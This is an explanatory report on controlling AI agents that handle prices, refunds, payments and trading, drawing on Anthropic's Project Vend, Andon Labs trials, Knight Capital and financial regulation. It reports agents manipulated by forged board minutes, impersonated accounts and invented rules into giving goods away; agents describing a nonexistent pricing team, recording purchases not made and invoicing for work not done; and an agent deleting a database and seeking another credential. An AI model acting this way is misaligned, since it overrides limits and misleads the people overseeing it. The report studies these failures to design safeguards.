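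Their prototype removes secrets before it stores anything, and it also discards the text of prompts, messages and commands. Their search found no credentials in the resulting ledger, but the ledger also doesn't show what the developer asked for. Investigators often need the prompt text, as they would to judge Kiro's part in Amazon's December outage. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, notes that Codex also leaves prompt text out of its telemetry by default. OpenAI's published example configuration includes it.

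Encryption offers a compromise. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the contents of each entry and lets a company reveal single entries to an auditor. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) can erase old contents while keeping proof of each decision. Its hash chain covers digests of the contents rather than the encrypted contents, so the chain can still be verified after the contents are erased.

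Storage is a small burden by comparison. The developer's logs took up 76 MB over about five months, and the reduced ledger took up 15 MB. At that rate, the full logs of 1,000 developers would come to roughly 170 GB a year. A second record like the one Dai and colleagues built would add one to three times that amount, which is still little for a company of that size. Companies that run many agents around the clock would need far more storage.

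Deleting logs early for privacy can block a release. Kainan and Hershman point out that the signed statement keeps its information even after a company deletes or edits the logs, but their gate blocks a release when a log no longer matches its digest. A company would therefore have to remove secrets before computing the digests, then keep the logs unchanged until the code passes the last gate.

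## Rules on prices, refunds and spending: Anthropic's AI-run shop

Agents that quote prices, grant refunds and order stock can do damage without touching any code, and a company can't roll back a promise to a customer the way it rolls back a faulty release. The best-documented case is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which a Claude model began running in 2025. The shop lost money at first and later did better, partly because Anthropic changed the steps the agent had to take before quoting a price.

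### What the shopkeeper could do

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the shop's first phase, which lasted about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, helped set up the shop. It was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius, ran the shop. Claudius had a starting balance, an instruction to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

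Claudius decided what to stock, set the prices at the checkout and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also search the web and keep notes. It could not send real emails, and the ones it wrote went to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler. Anthropic mentions no limit on the prices Claudius could set or the discounts it could promise.

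The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to make Claudius misbehave. One asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then asked for cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. Employees also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

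When an employee pointed out that 99% of customers qualified for the shop's 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. It turned down profitable offers too, such as $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

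### Procedures in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase. The shop had expanded to New York and London, and it now rarely had a week with a negative profit margin. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything for them.

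Anthropic says required procedures were among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius often quoted customers a price before anyone knew the cost. Later, when a customer asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering, which gave it facts to weigh against the customer's wishes. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

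The procedure was a written instruction, so Claudius could still have skipped it. By contrast, Anthropic enforced a limit on purchases by giving the agent no way to pay, which meant a person had to complete each purchase.

It is hard to tell how much the procedures contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have reduced the shop's losses even if its weaknesses remained.

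### Why the AI manager was a weak check

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour set sales targets and announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the ratio alone does not prove that Seymour was careless. Refunds, which cost the shop the full price rather than part of it as a discount does, are better evidence. They tripled under Seymour, and store credits doubled.

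Such a shift can save very little. For example, a hypothetical shop that grants 100 discounts of $2.50 and 10 refunds of $10 gives away $350. If it cuts the discounts to 20 but triples the refunds to 30, it still gives away $350. Anthropic did not publish the actual amounts, but it concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite Seymour. A limit on the total value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts would have been harder to get around than pressure to reduce discounts.

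Anthropic's main explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. It suspects that training to be helpful made them treat customers as a friend would. When an engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions in January, neither agent objected. A human employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Seymour and Claudius also sometimes talked all night, and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Unlike Claude Code's reviewer model, Seymour saw the other agent's arguments. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, in part because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

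### Journalists, forged documents and $5 laptops

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that nearly 70 of them tested the first. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius announced two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, which it gave away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

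A person had to approve purchases in that version, but the PlayStation still arrived. The journalist running the experiment was the approver and had good reason to let odd orders through, so the result is weak evidence of how a shop's real manager would have acted.

The second version, managed by Seymour, could place orders of up to $80 each without approval. A reporter then posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes looked like fraud, and Seymour asked for confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again. Despite their suspicions, the agents could still change the prices, and no check outside their conversation stopped them from changing their decision.

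Andon Labs had seen similar failures at other companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with more than 500 users. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

Someone created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and got the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent saw only users' names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. Nobody received a laptop, because a person still made the final purchase.

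One agent described controls that did not exist. When asked who made sure prices were fair, it invented a four-person pricing team, named its members, and said at least two of them reviewed every change.

These agents ran on models that are now more than a year old, and the results since then are mixed. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, said he did not think people could run the office machine much better. In a trial with Fortune's journalists before a conference, an agent buying supplies for the attendees refused a request backed by a forged letter from a hotel, but it also recorded purchases it had not made.

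On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had three leading models launch five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out to average losses of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost the least, made no sales. The losses are weak evidence about the models' judgment because few new businesses make a profit in three days.

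### Moving a rule out of the model

Claudius broke its own rules about discounts because the rules were only text in its input. A business can put the same rules into software between the agent and the checkout. The agent then cannot change a price or pay a refund directly, and can only submit a structured request, which is a form with fixed fields.

In the online shop, for example, a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn. The agent decides that a refund is fair and submits a request with the order number, the amount ($60) and the reason (damaged goods). The software looks up the order in the shop's own records. It checks that the logged-in customer placed the order, that the shop received the payment, and that this refund plus any earlier ones does not exceed that payment.

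The software then pays the refund with a credential that the agent never holds, refuses it and returns the reason, or queues the request for an employee. A moving story in the chat does not directly affect these checks, because the software reads only the fields and the records. The story can still affect what the agent enters in the fields. If the agent wrongly enters "damaged goods", the software will accept that unless it requires a photograph or a returned parcel.

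Many of the mistakes in these shops would have failed a simple check.

| What the agent did | Rule that software could enforce | Record it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Refuse a price below cost plus a set margin | What the shop paid for each item |
| Sent customers to a nonexistent Venmo account | Insert the payment details automatically | The shop's real account |
| Sold $50 of credit for $1 | Sell credit only at face value | The amount the customer has paid |
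| Agreed to sell laptops to an impostor for $5 | Identify staff by account number, not by name | A list of staff accounts |
| Set every price to zero | Send any price cut above 30% to a named person | Current prices |

Seymour's rule about margins was already precise enough for software to check every sale. With a minimum margin of 50%, an item that cost $40 must sell for at least $80. But a strict rule would also stop the shop from selling off sandwiches that are about to expire, so a person or a separate rule for old stock has to handle such exceptions. Spotting the chance to sell a $15 pack of drinks for $100, or recognizing that the onion contract was illegal, would have taken more than a simple rule.

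The records also have to stay outside the model, because an agent that loses track of its past purchases can't keep a reliable running total of its spending. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent forgets past orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at one time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent at a San Francisco store that had forgotten a policy it wrote itself.

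### Two $300 payments and a $500 threshold

The online shop also lets an agent pay suppliers. It sets an approval threshold of $500, above which the finance manager has to agree. (The size of the threshold depends on the same comparison of losses and checking costs as for permission prompts.)

Suppose the agent pays the packaging supplier $300 in the morning and requests another $300 for the same supplier in the afternoon. A $500 limit on single payments allows both, so $600 leaves the company without anyone's approval. This can happen without the agent trying to evade the limit. The supplier may have sent two invoices, or the same invoice twice, or a fraudster may have learned what the limit is.

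The software therefore also needs a *cumulative limit*, like the daily total that companies set for clerks. Before each payment it calculates

total = amount already paid to this supplier today + amount requested

and sends the request to the finance manager if the total exceeds $500.

| Request | Limit on single payments | Supplier's total for the day | Decision under the cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|
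| 10:00, $300 | Allow | $300 | Allow |
| 14:00, $300 | Allow | $600 | Send to the finance manager |

The manager should see both payments and both invoices, since a duplicate is hard to spot when one appears alone. If the manager approves the second payment, the total becomes $600, and any further payment to that supplier that day also needs approval.

This rule also has gaps. If the agent can add suppliers, it can pay the same fraudster under two names, so the software should group payments by bank account and require approval for new accounts. Payments at 23:50 and 00:10 count toward different daily limits, but a limit over any 24-hour period would count them together. As with the refund function, simultaneous requests can together exceed the limit unless the software reserves the first amount before it considers the second.

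The damage the agent could do also grows with the number of suppliers. With 30 approved suppliers, it could pay out $15,000 a day without exceeding any supplier's limit. The shop can also cap total daily payments to all suppliers at, say, $2,000. US law requires brokers to apply comparable limits to trading orders before they reach a market.

The $80 limit at The Wall Street Journal applied to each order separately. It would have stopped the agent from buying another PlayStation on its own, but twelve $80 orders would have used $960 of its $1,000 starting balance. The balance did not cap total spending, since the first version of the agent had ended up more than $1,000 in debt. No limit on purchases would have stopped the agent from giving stock away.

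A spending limit also doesn't control what an agent charges other people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer and had to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One, running on Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices. The seven agents spent only about $360 in total on purchases, while running the models cost about $2,800. A business needs separate limits on payments, invoices and the agent's own running costs.

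Human approval helps only if the person can judge the request. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that people still had to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions at Andon Labs' San Francisco store. By then, the store had gone through $40,000 of its $100,000. The approvals may have prevented worse losses, but they had not made the store a good business.

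### What a signed payment mandate proves

The shop's own software can check what its agent does. When a customer sends an agent to buy something, the shop also needs to know whether the customer authorized the purchase, because a customer who did not can dispute the charge and get the money back.

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases made by AI agents, with support from more than 60 companies. It relies on *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the customer has authorized. As Google first described it, a customer who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later without asking again signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a blue jacket for no more than $120 before Friday.

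When the agent finds a jacket for $110, the seller and the payment company can check the signature and compare the purchase with the conditions. A $130 jacket fails the check, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it. The software must also record that the mandate has been used. Otherwise, the agent could buy a second $110 jacket under the same permission, the same problem as with the two $300 payments.

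As with the signed records of agents' work, a valid signature proves only that someone with the customer's key agreed to these exact terms. It doesn't prove that the customer read them, or that the person holding the phone was the customer. An intent mandate is weaker evidence than a cart mandate that the customer agreed to a particular jacket, because the customer never saw the jacket. If the customer wanted a rain jacket and the agent bought a woolen one, the mandate shows that the purchase met the written conditions. The two sides can still argue about whether those conditions expressed what the customer meant, but they can refer to a fixed text instead of someone's memory of a chat.

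Mandates are not yet a normal part of card payments. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* reported that EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, was still developing a way for payment companies to find out what a consumer had authorized an agent to do. Merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange that information.

AP2 also has competitors. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to make several of them work together. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues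 that agents need limits and human authorization that others can verify cryptographically. He writes that the question of who is behind an agent's transaction remains unresolved. His organization develops such standards and stands to gain from his proposal, but his description of the problem matches EMVCo's unfinished work.

For now, a business that accepts orders from agents should treat a mandate as useful evidence when the customer's payment service provides one. The business still needs its usual fraud checks and refund policy.

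### Following the rules every time

Before a company lets an agent handle refunds, it can test how well the agent follows a written policy. The best-known test is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024. The agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline, with a policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders. A second language model plays the customer. The software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it treated the customer politely.

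Tau-bench also repeats each task, and measures how often the agent succeeds in every one of several trials. The name for this measure is pass^k, where k is the number of trials. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that gets a task right 90% of the time gets it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. The researchers average this eight-in-a-row rate over a benchmark's tasks, so the result depends on how the failures are spread. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%.

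In the original tests, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. When it tried each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

Average scores have since risen a lot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.9% on the shop tasks and 98.2% on the telephone company tasks of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. If every task were equally hard, those averages would correspond to a pass^8 of about 39% and 86%. The real figures would be higher, because failures usually cluster in the harder tasks. These scores are a year old, and newer models may well do better, but a business should still ask for the result over repeated trials as well as the average.

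Customers can choose how often to try, unlike most test scripts. If an agent wrongly grants a refund 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting one, assuming the attempts are independent. Customers also tell each other what worked. At The Wall Street Journal, one success was enough to make the goods free for everybody. Honest requests cause a milder version of this problem, since a business that gets 1,000 a day will make 20 wrong decisions daily at a 2% error rate.

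A benchmark can also mark a reasonable decision as wrong. On one airline task, the policy prohibited changes to a basic economy ticket, and the test expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, after which the customer could change the flight. The test counted this as a failure. An airline might welcome this help, or it might see a loophole that other customers would learn about. Software that enforced the written rules would have allowed both steps, so the airline would have to change the rules to close the loophole.

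### When a company has to honor what its chatbot said

Software can block a refund that an agent has promised, but the company may still owe the money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within that time, and sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy correctly.

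The tribunal found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, meaning it had carelessly given false information to someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, or about C$812 including interest and fees.

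The decision has limited legal force because the Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000 and its decisions do not bind any court. Air Canada also presented a weak defense, citing its contract terms without giving the tribunal the relevant part. A court in another country could apply different rules on misrepresentation, or enforce a disclaimer that the customer had clearly accepted. Given the date, the chatbot was probably an older, scripted kind, so the tribunal did not have to consider how unpredictable a language model can be.

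The reasoning is likely to persuade other courts in similar cases anyway, since companies have long been responsible for what their websites and employees tell customers. It would help a customer much less if the offer was absurd. One of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and a buyer would struggle to convince a court that relying on that offer was reasonable. A business therefore stands to lose more money from believable mistakes, such as stating a refund period of 90 days instead of 30.

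A company can reduce this risk by having the software insert the current policy text whenever a customer asks about refunds, so the agent doesn't write its own version. It can also have the agent submit a refund request before promising anything, and tell the customer only what the software has approved. Claudius's research procedure followed the same order, with the agent gathering facts before giving a quote. If a wrong promise still gets through, the company needs the chat log and the version of the policy that applied that day, to compare with any record the customer kept, such as Moffatt's screenshot.

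## Limits on automated trading: Knight Capital and the market access rule

US stockbrokers, unlike shops, cannot choose whether to cap what their software spends. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block excessive or mistaken orders before they reach it. The rule applied to Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software nevertheless made millions of trades that no customer had asked for, and the company lost more than $460 million.

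Knight's software followed fixed instructions that programmers had written, and it contained no language model. The fullest account of what it did is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them.

### The eighth server

Knight sent orders to the market through an automated router called SMARS. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones, so an order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100 each. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold the full amount.

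The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. The programmers reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag now selected the new program on servers with the new code, but it still switched on Power Peg on any server without it.

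Power Peg could also no longer stop itself, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked its traded shares to another part of the software and had not retested Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. This probably could not expose faults early, as gradual releases often do, because the exchange's program had not started and few if any orders would have carried the flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody else checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

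When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

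### Ninety-seven emails and a rollback

Knight's systems had detected the problem before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, they sent 97 emails to a group of employees about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". An engineer who recognized the name would have known that no order should be reaching Power Peg. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its employees generally did not read them. The emails also did not make the system wait for an answer, as a permission prompt would.

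Soon after 9:30, senior employees saw on the company's risk-monitoring screen that large positions were building up. The screen showed trades only after they had happened, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits the trades might have broken. The positions were in an account that held both trades Knight could not match to a customer's order and positions from other sources, so the employees could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

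The engineers then tried to roll back the release by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because new orders with the flag now started Power Peg on those servers as well. Rolling back a faulty release is normally safe, but only if the earlier version still works with incoming orders.

Knight had no instructions telling its engineers when to disconnect SMARS from the market, so the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. The company did know how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

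### What the rule required

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that trade with their own money, trade for customers, or let customers trade through the brokers' connections.

Before an order goes to the market, the broker's controls must check it against credit limits for each customer and a capital limit for the whole firm. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it cannot leave them to the customers whose orders they limit. As an exception, a broker can hand some regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker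 Dealers with Market Access*.

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight had failed on each of the following points.

| Requirement | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit connected to the entry of orders |
| Reject erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks on orders entering SMARS, but no adequate check on those leaving it |
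| Manage the other risks of market access | No second check on new code in SMARS and no procedure for responding to incidents |
| Keep a written description of the controls | A document that was still incomplete a year after the rule took effect |
| Review whether the controls are effective | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in SMARS |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

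Knight had a price check that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because customers had sent them before the market opened. It might not have helped much anyway, since a single order from Power Peg could look normal and the fault was visible only when the orders were added up.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. For each customer order, the software could have checked that

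shares traded + shares in orders still open ≤ shares the customer ordered

This has the same form as the rule that a shop's refunds must never exceed the payment. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

### Why the rule did not prevent the loss

The market access rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves each broker to design and assess its own. Knight's compliance department assessed the company's controls in 2011 and concluded that the company complied. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which couldn't reveal whether any were missing. Employees later disagreed about whether the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to note that they existed.

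Knight also had a warning. After a recovery exercise in October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012 without noticing a drafting error that made it defective. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all eight believed that Knight complied. Correct wording would have made the certificate untrue and would not have protected the company. An annual signature gives an executive a reason to ask hard questions, but the people answering them are the same people whose reviews missed the problem.

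Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight had a much stronger reason to avoid the loss than to avoid the fine. The threat of a larger fine would have done little to prevent the failure, because Knight already thought it was complying. An outside test of the controls before August 2012, such as deliberately making SMARS send too many orders, might have done more.

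Although it is easier to judge whether a design was reasonable after it fails, two of the missing controls, a second person checking the installation and a limit that actually blocks orders, were neither new nor difficult. The rule explicitly required the limit.

### A limit that counts orders already sent

The SEC also criticized the position limits that some of Knight's trading groups did have, because the limits did not count outstanding orders. Suppose a broker limits its software to $1 million of unwanted exposure, and a fault makes the software send 100 orders within a second, each to buy $50,000 of shares. If the last order goes out before the exchange has confirmed any purchase, a limit that does not count outstanding orders would not block any of them, even though they total $5 million.

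If the limit counts only completed purchases, each order appears to be the first, and the broker may end up with $5 million of shares. The check should instead calculate

exposure = value of filled orders + value of open orders + value of the new order

| Order | Exposure counting filled orders only | Exposure counting open orders too |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50,000, allow | $50,000, allow |
| 20th | $50,000, allow | $1,000,000, allow |
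| 21st | $50,000, refuse nothing | $1,050,000, refuse |

When an order is filled, its value moves from open orders to filled orders, and the total stays the same. When the exchange confirms a cancellation, the software subtracts the order's value from the total. A shop does the same thing when it reserves the amount of the first of two simultaneous payments before considering the second.

The broker also has to decide whether its software should measure exposure by subtracting sales from purchases or by adding them together. Subtracting would have put Knight's final exposure at $350 million, when its positions added up to $6.65 billion. Subtracting makes sense when one position protects against a loss on the other, but Knight's positions were in different companies and it could lose money on both.

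Many open orders are never filled. If a limit counts them, a broker that offers to trade hundreds of stocks at once needs a higher limit, because it would keep reaching a tight one without taking much risk. Even a generous limit would have helped Knight. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. A working firm-wide limit of $100 million, for example, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7% on those positions as it did on the full $6.65 billion, the mistake would have cost around $7 million.

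### What FINRA has said about AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's oversight, has commented on AI agents several times since December 2025. It has not yet made a rule about them.

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that their results are hard to trace. It listed questions for firms to consider, including where to have a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict them. For generative AI in general, it suggested logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted that the report created no new legal obligations.

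In January 2026 Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described the kinds of agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including agents that write software and agents that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. The post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements.

FINRA's latest annual report, from 7 December 2026, suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access, keep them out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, log their activity in detail, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, double the share a year earlier.

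| Source | Status | What it means for a broker using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Binding | Limits and checks apply to every order the broker sends to a market, even if an agent chose it |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding | The broker must have a reasonably designed system of supervision, whatever technology it uses |
| FINRA's annual reports and Ruppert's post | Observations and suggestions | Useful in designing that system, but not separate duties |
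| FINRA's guidance on AI tools | Still in preparation in October 2026 | None yet |

The last row comes from the policy agenda that FINRA published on 12 October, after holding a roundtable on AI in September. The suggestions may already matter, because a broker that gives an agent access to its trading system must be able to show that its supervision is reasonable, and an examiner could ask why it rejected FINRA's advice.

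Another binding requirement concerns the registration of people who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists a 2016 notice on the subject. If a coding agent significantly modifies a strategy, the broker presumably still needs a registered person to take responsibility for the change. Ruppert's post mentions software development agents but does not discuss this requirement.

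Some brokers already let their customers' agents trade. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* reports that none of the services in one study allowed an agent to deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. The broker Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time, but they are responsible for all its trades, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Like Knight's monitoring screen, a notification after the trade only helps if someone is watching. The market access rule can stop an agent from exceeding a customer's credit limit, but not from losing the customer's savings on a series of bad trades within that limit.

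### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

The clearest similarity between SMARS and a busy AI agent is that both can act faster than the people supervising them can investigate. A limit therefore has to take effect without waiting for someone to understand what is going wrong. It also has to cover the combined total of an agent's actions, because an agent, like Power Peg, can do great damage through actions that each look acceptable.

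Businesses that use agents also need a stop control, and Knight's experience suggests how to design one. Named employees should be allowed to use it before they know what caused the problem. It should cut off the agent's access from outside the harness, since the harness itself may have failed. A business should test it on ordinary tasks too, because stopping an agent halfway could leave a customer charged for an order that the shop never recorded.

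But a stop control can only limit damage that is still happening. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single request, so there was nothing to interrupt.

The larger difference is that share orders are easy to measure. Every order specifies a stock, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, so software can use the market price to calculate the order's dollar value and add it to a running total. An email to a customer or a change to a server's settings has no market price. A business can count these actions instead, as Meta does when it caps the number of code changes from each runbook. But a count is a poor measure of harm, since even a cap of one deletion a day would have allowed the deletion at PocketOS.

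Orders also have to go through a connection that the broker controls, so the broker can put the check there. An agent that can run commands may have dozens of ways to reach the same system. SMARS would not have looked for another route if a limit had blocked it, but an agent might search for a different credential, as the one at PocketOS did. To impose the kind of limit that the SEC requires of brokers, a business first has to restrict the agent to one route and put the limit there.

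## What laws and official frameworks require

The market access rule applies only to brokers. Lawmakers have written few rules specifically for AI agents in other businesses, so companies mostly have to work out how broader laws apply to their agents. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to show that they control the systems behind their accounts. Singapore's government has published detailed advice on agents, but companies don't have to follow it.

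| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that build or use AI for certain purposes |
| AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | Binding since August 2026 | Companies that build systems that talk to people |
| AI Act: helping staff understand AI | Binding since February 2025, loosened in July 2026 | All companies that build or use AI systems |
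| EU guidelines on what counts as high-risk | Draft, not binding | The same companies, and national regulators |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Binding | Companies that file accounts with the SEC, and their auditors |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary, updated in May 2026 | Any organization that uses agents |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, not specific to agents | Any organization |

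### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its maker intends it for a purpose listed in Annex III. For most businesses, the important purposes are hiring, managing workers, judging whether a person can repay a loan, and pricing life or health insurance.

The list of high-risk uses does not include writing code, paying suppliers or granting refunds. The high-risk duties would therefore not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database or Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, even if both had been in Europe and the duties had already applied. But the agent that fired a worker at Andon Labs' San Francisco store would probably have counted as high-risk, because the list includes decisions to end someone's employment.

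The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each decision, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Splitting one high-risk task between several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the Commission treats the agents as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

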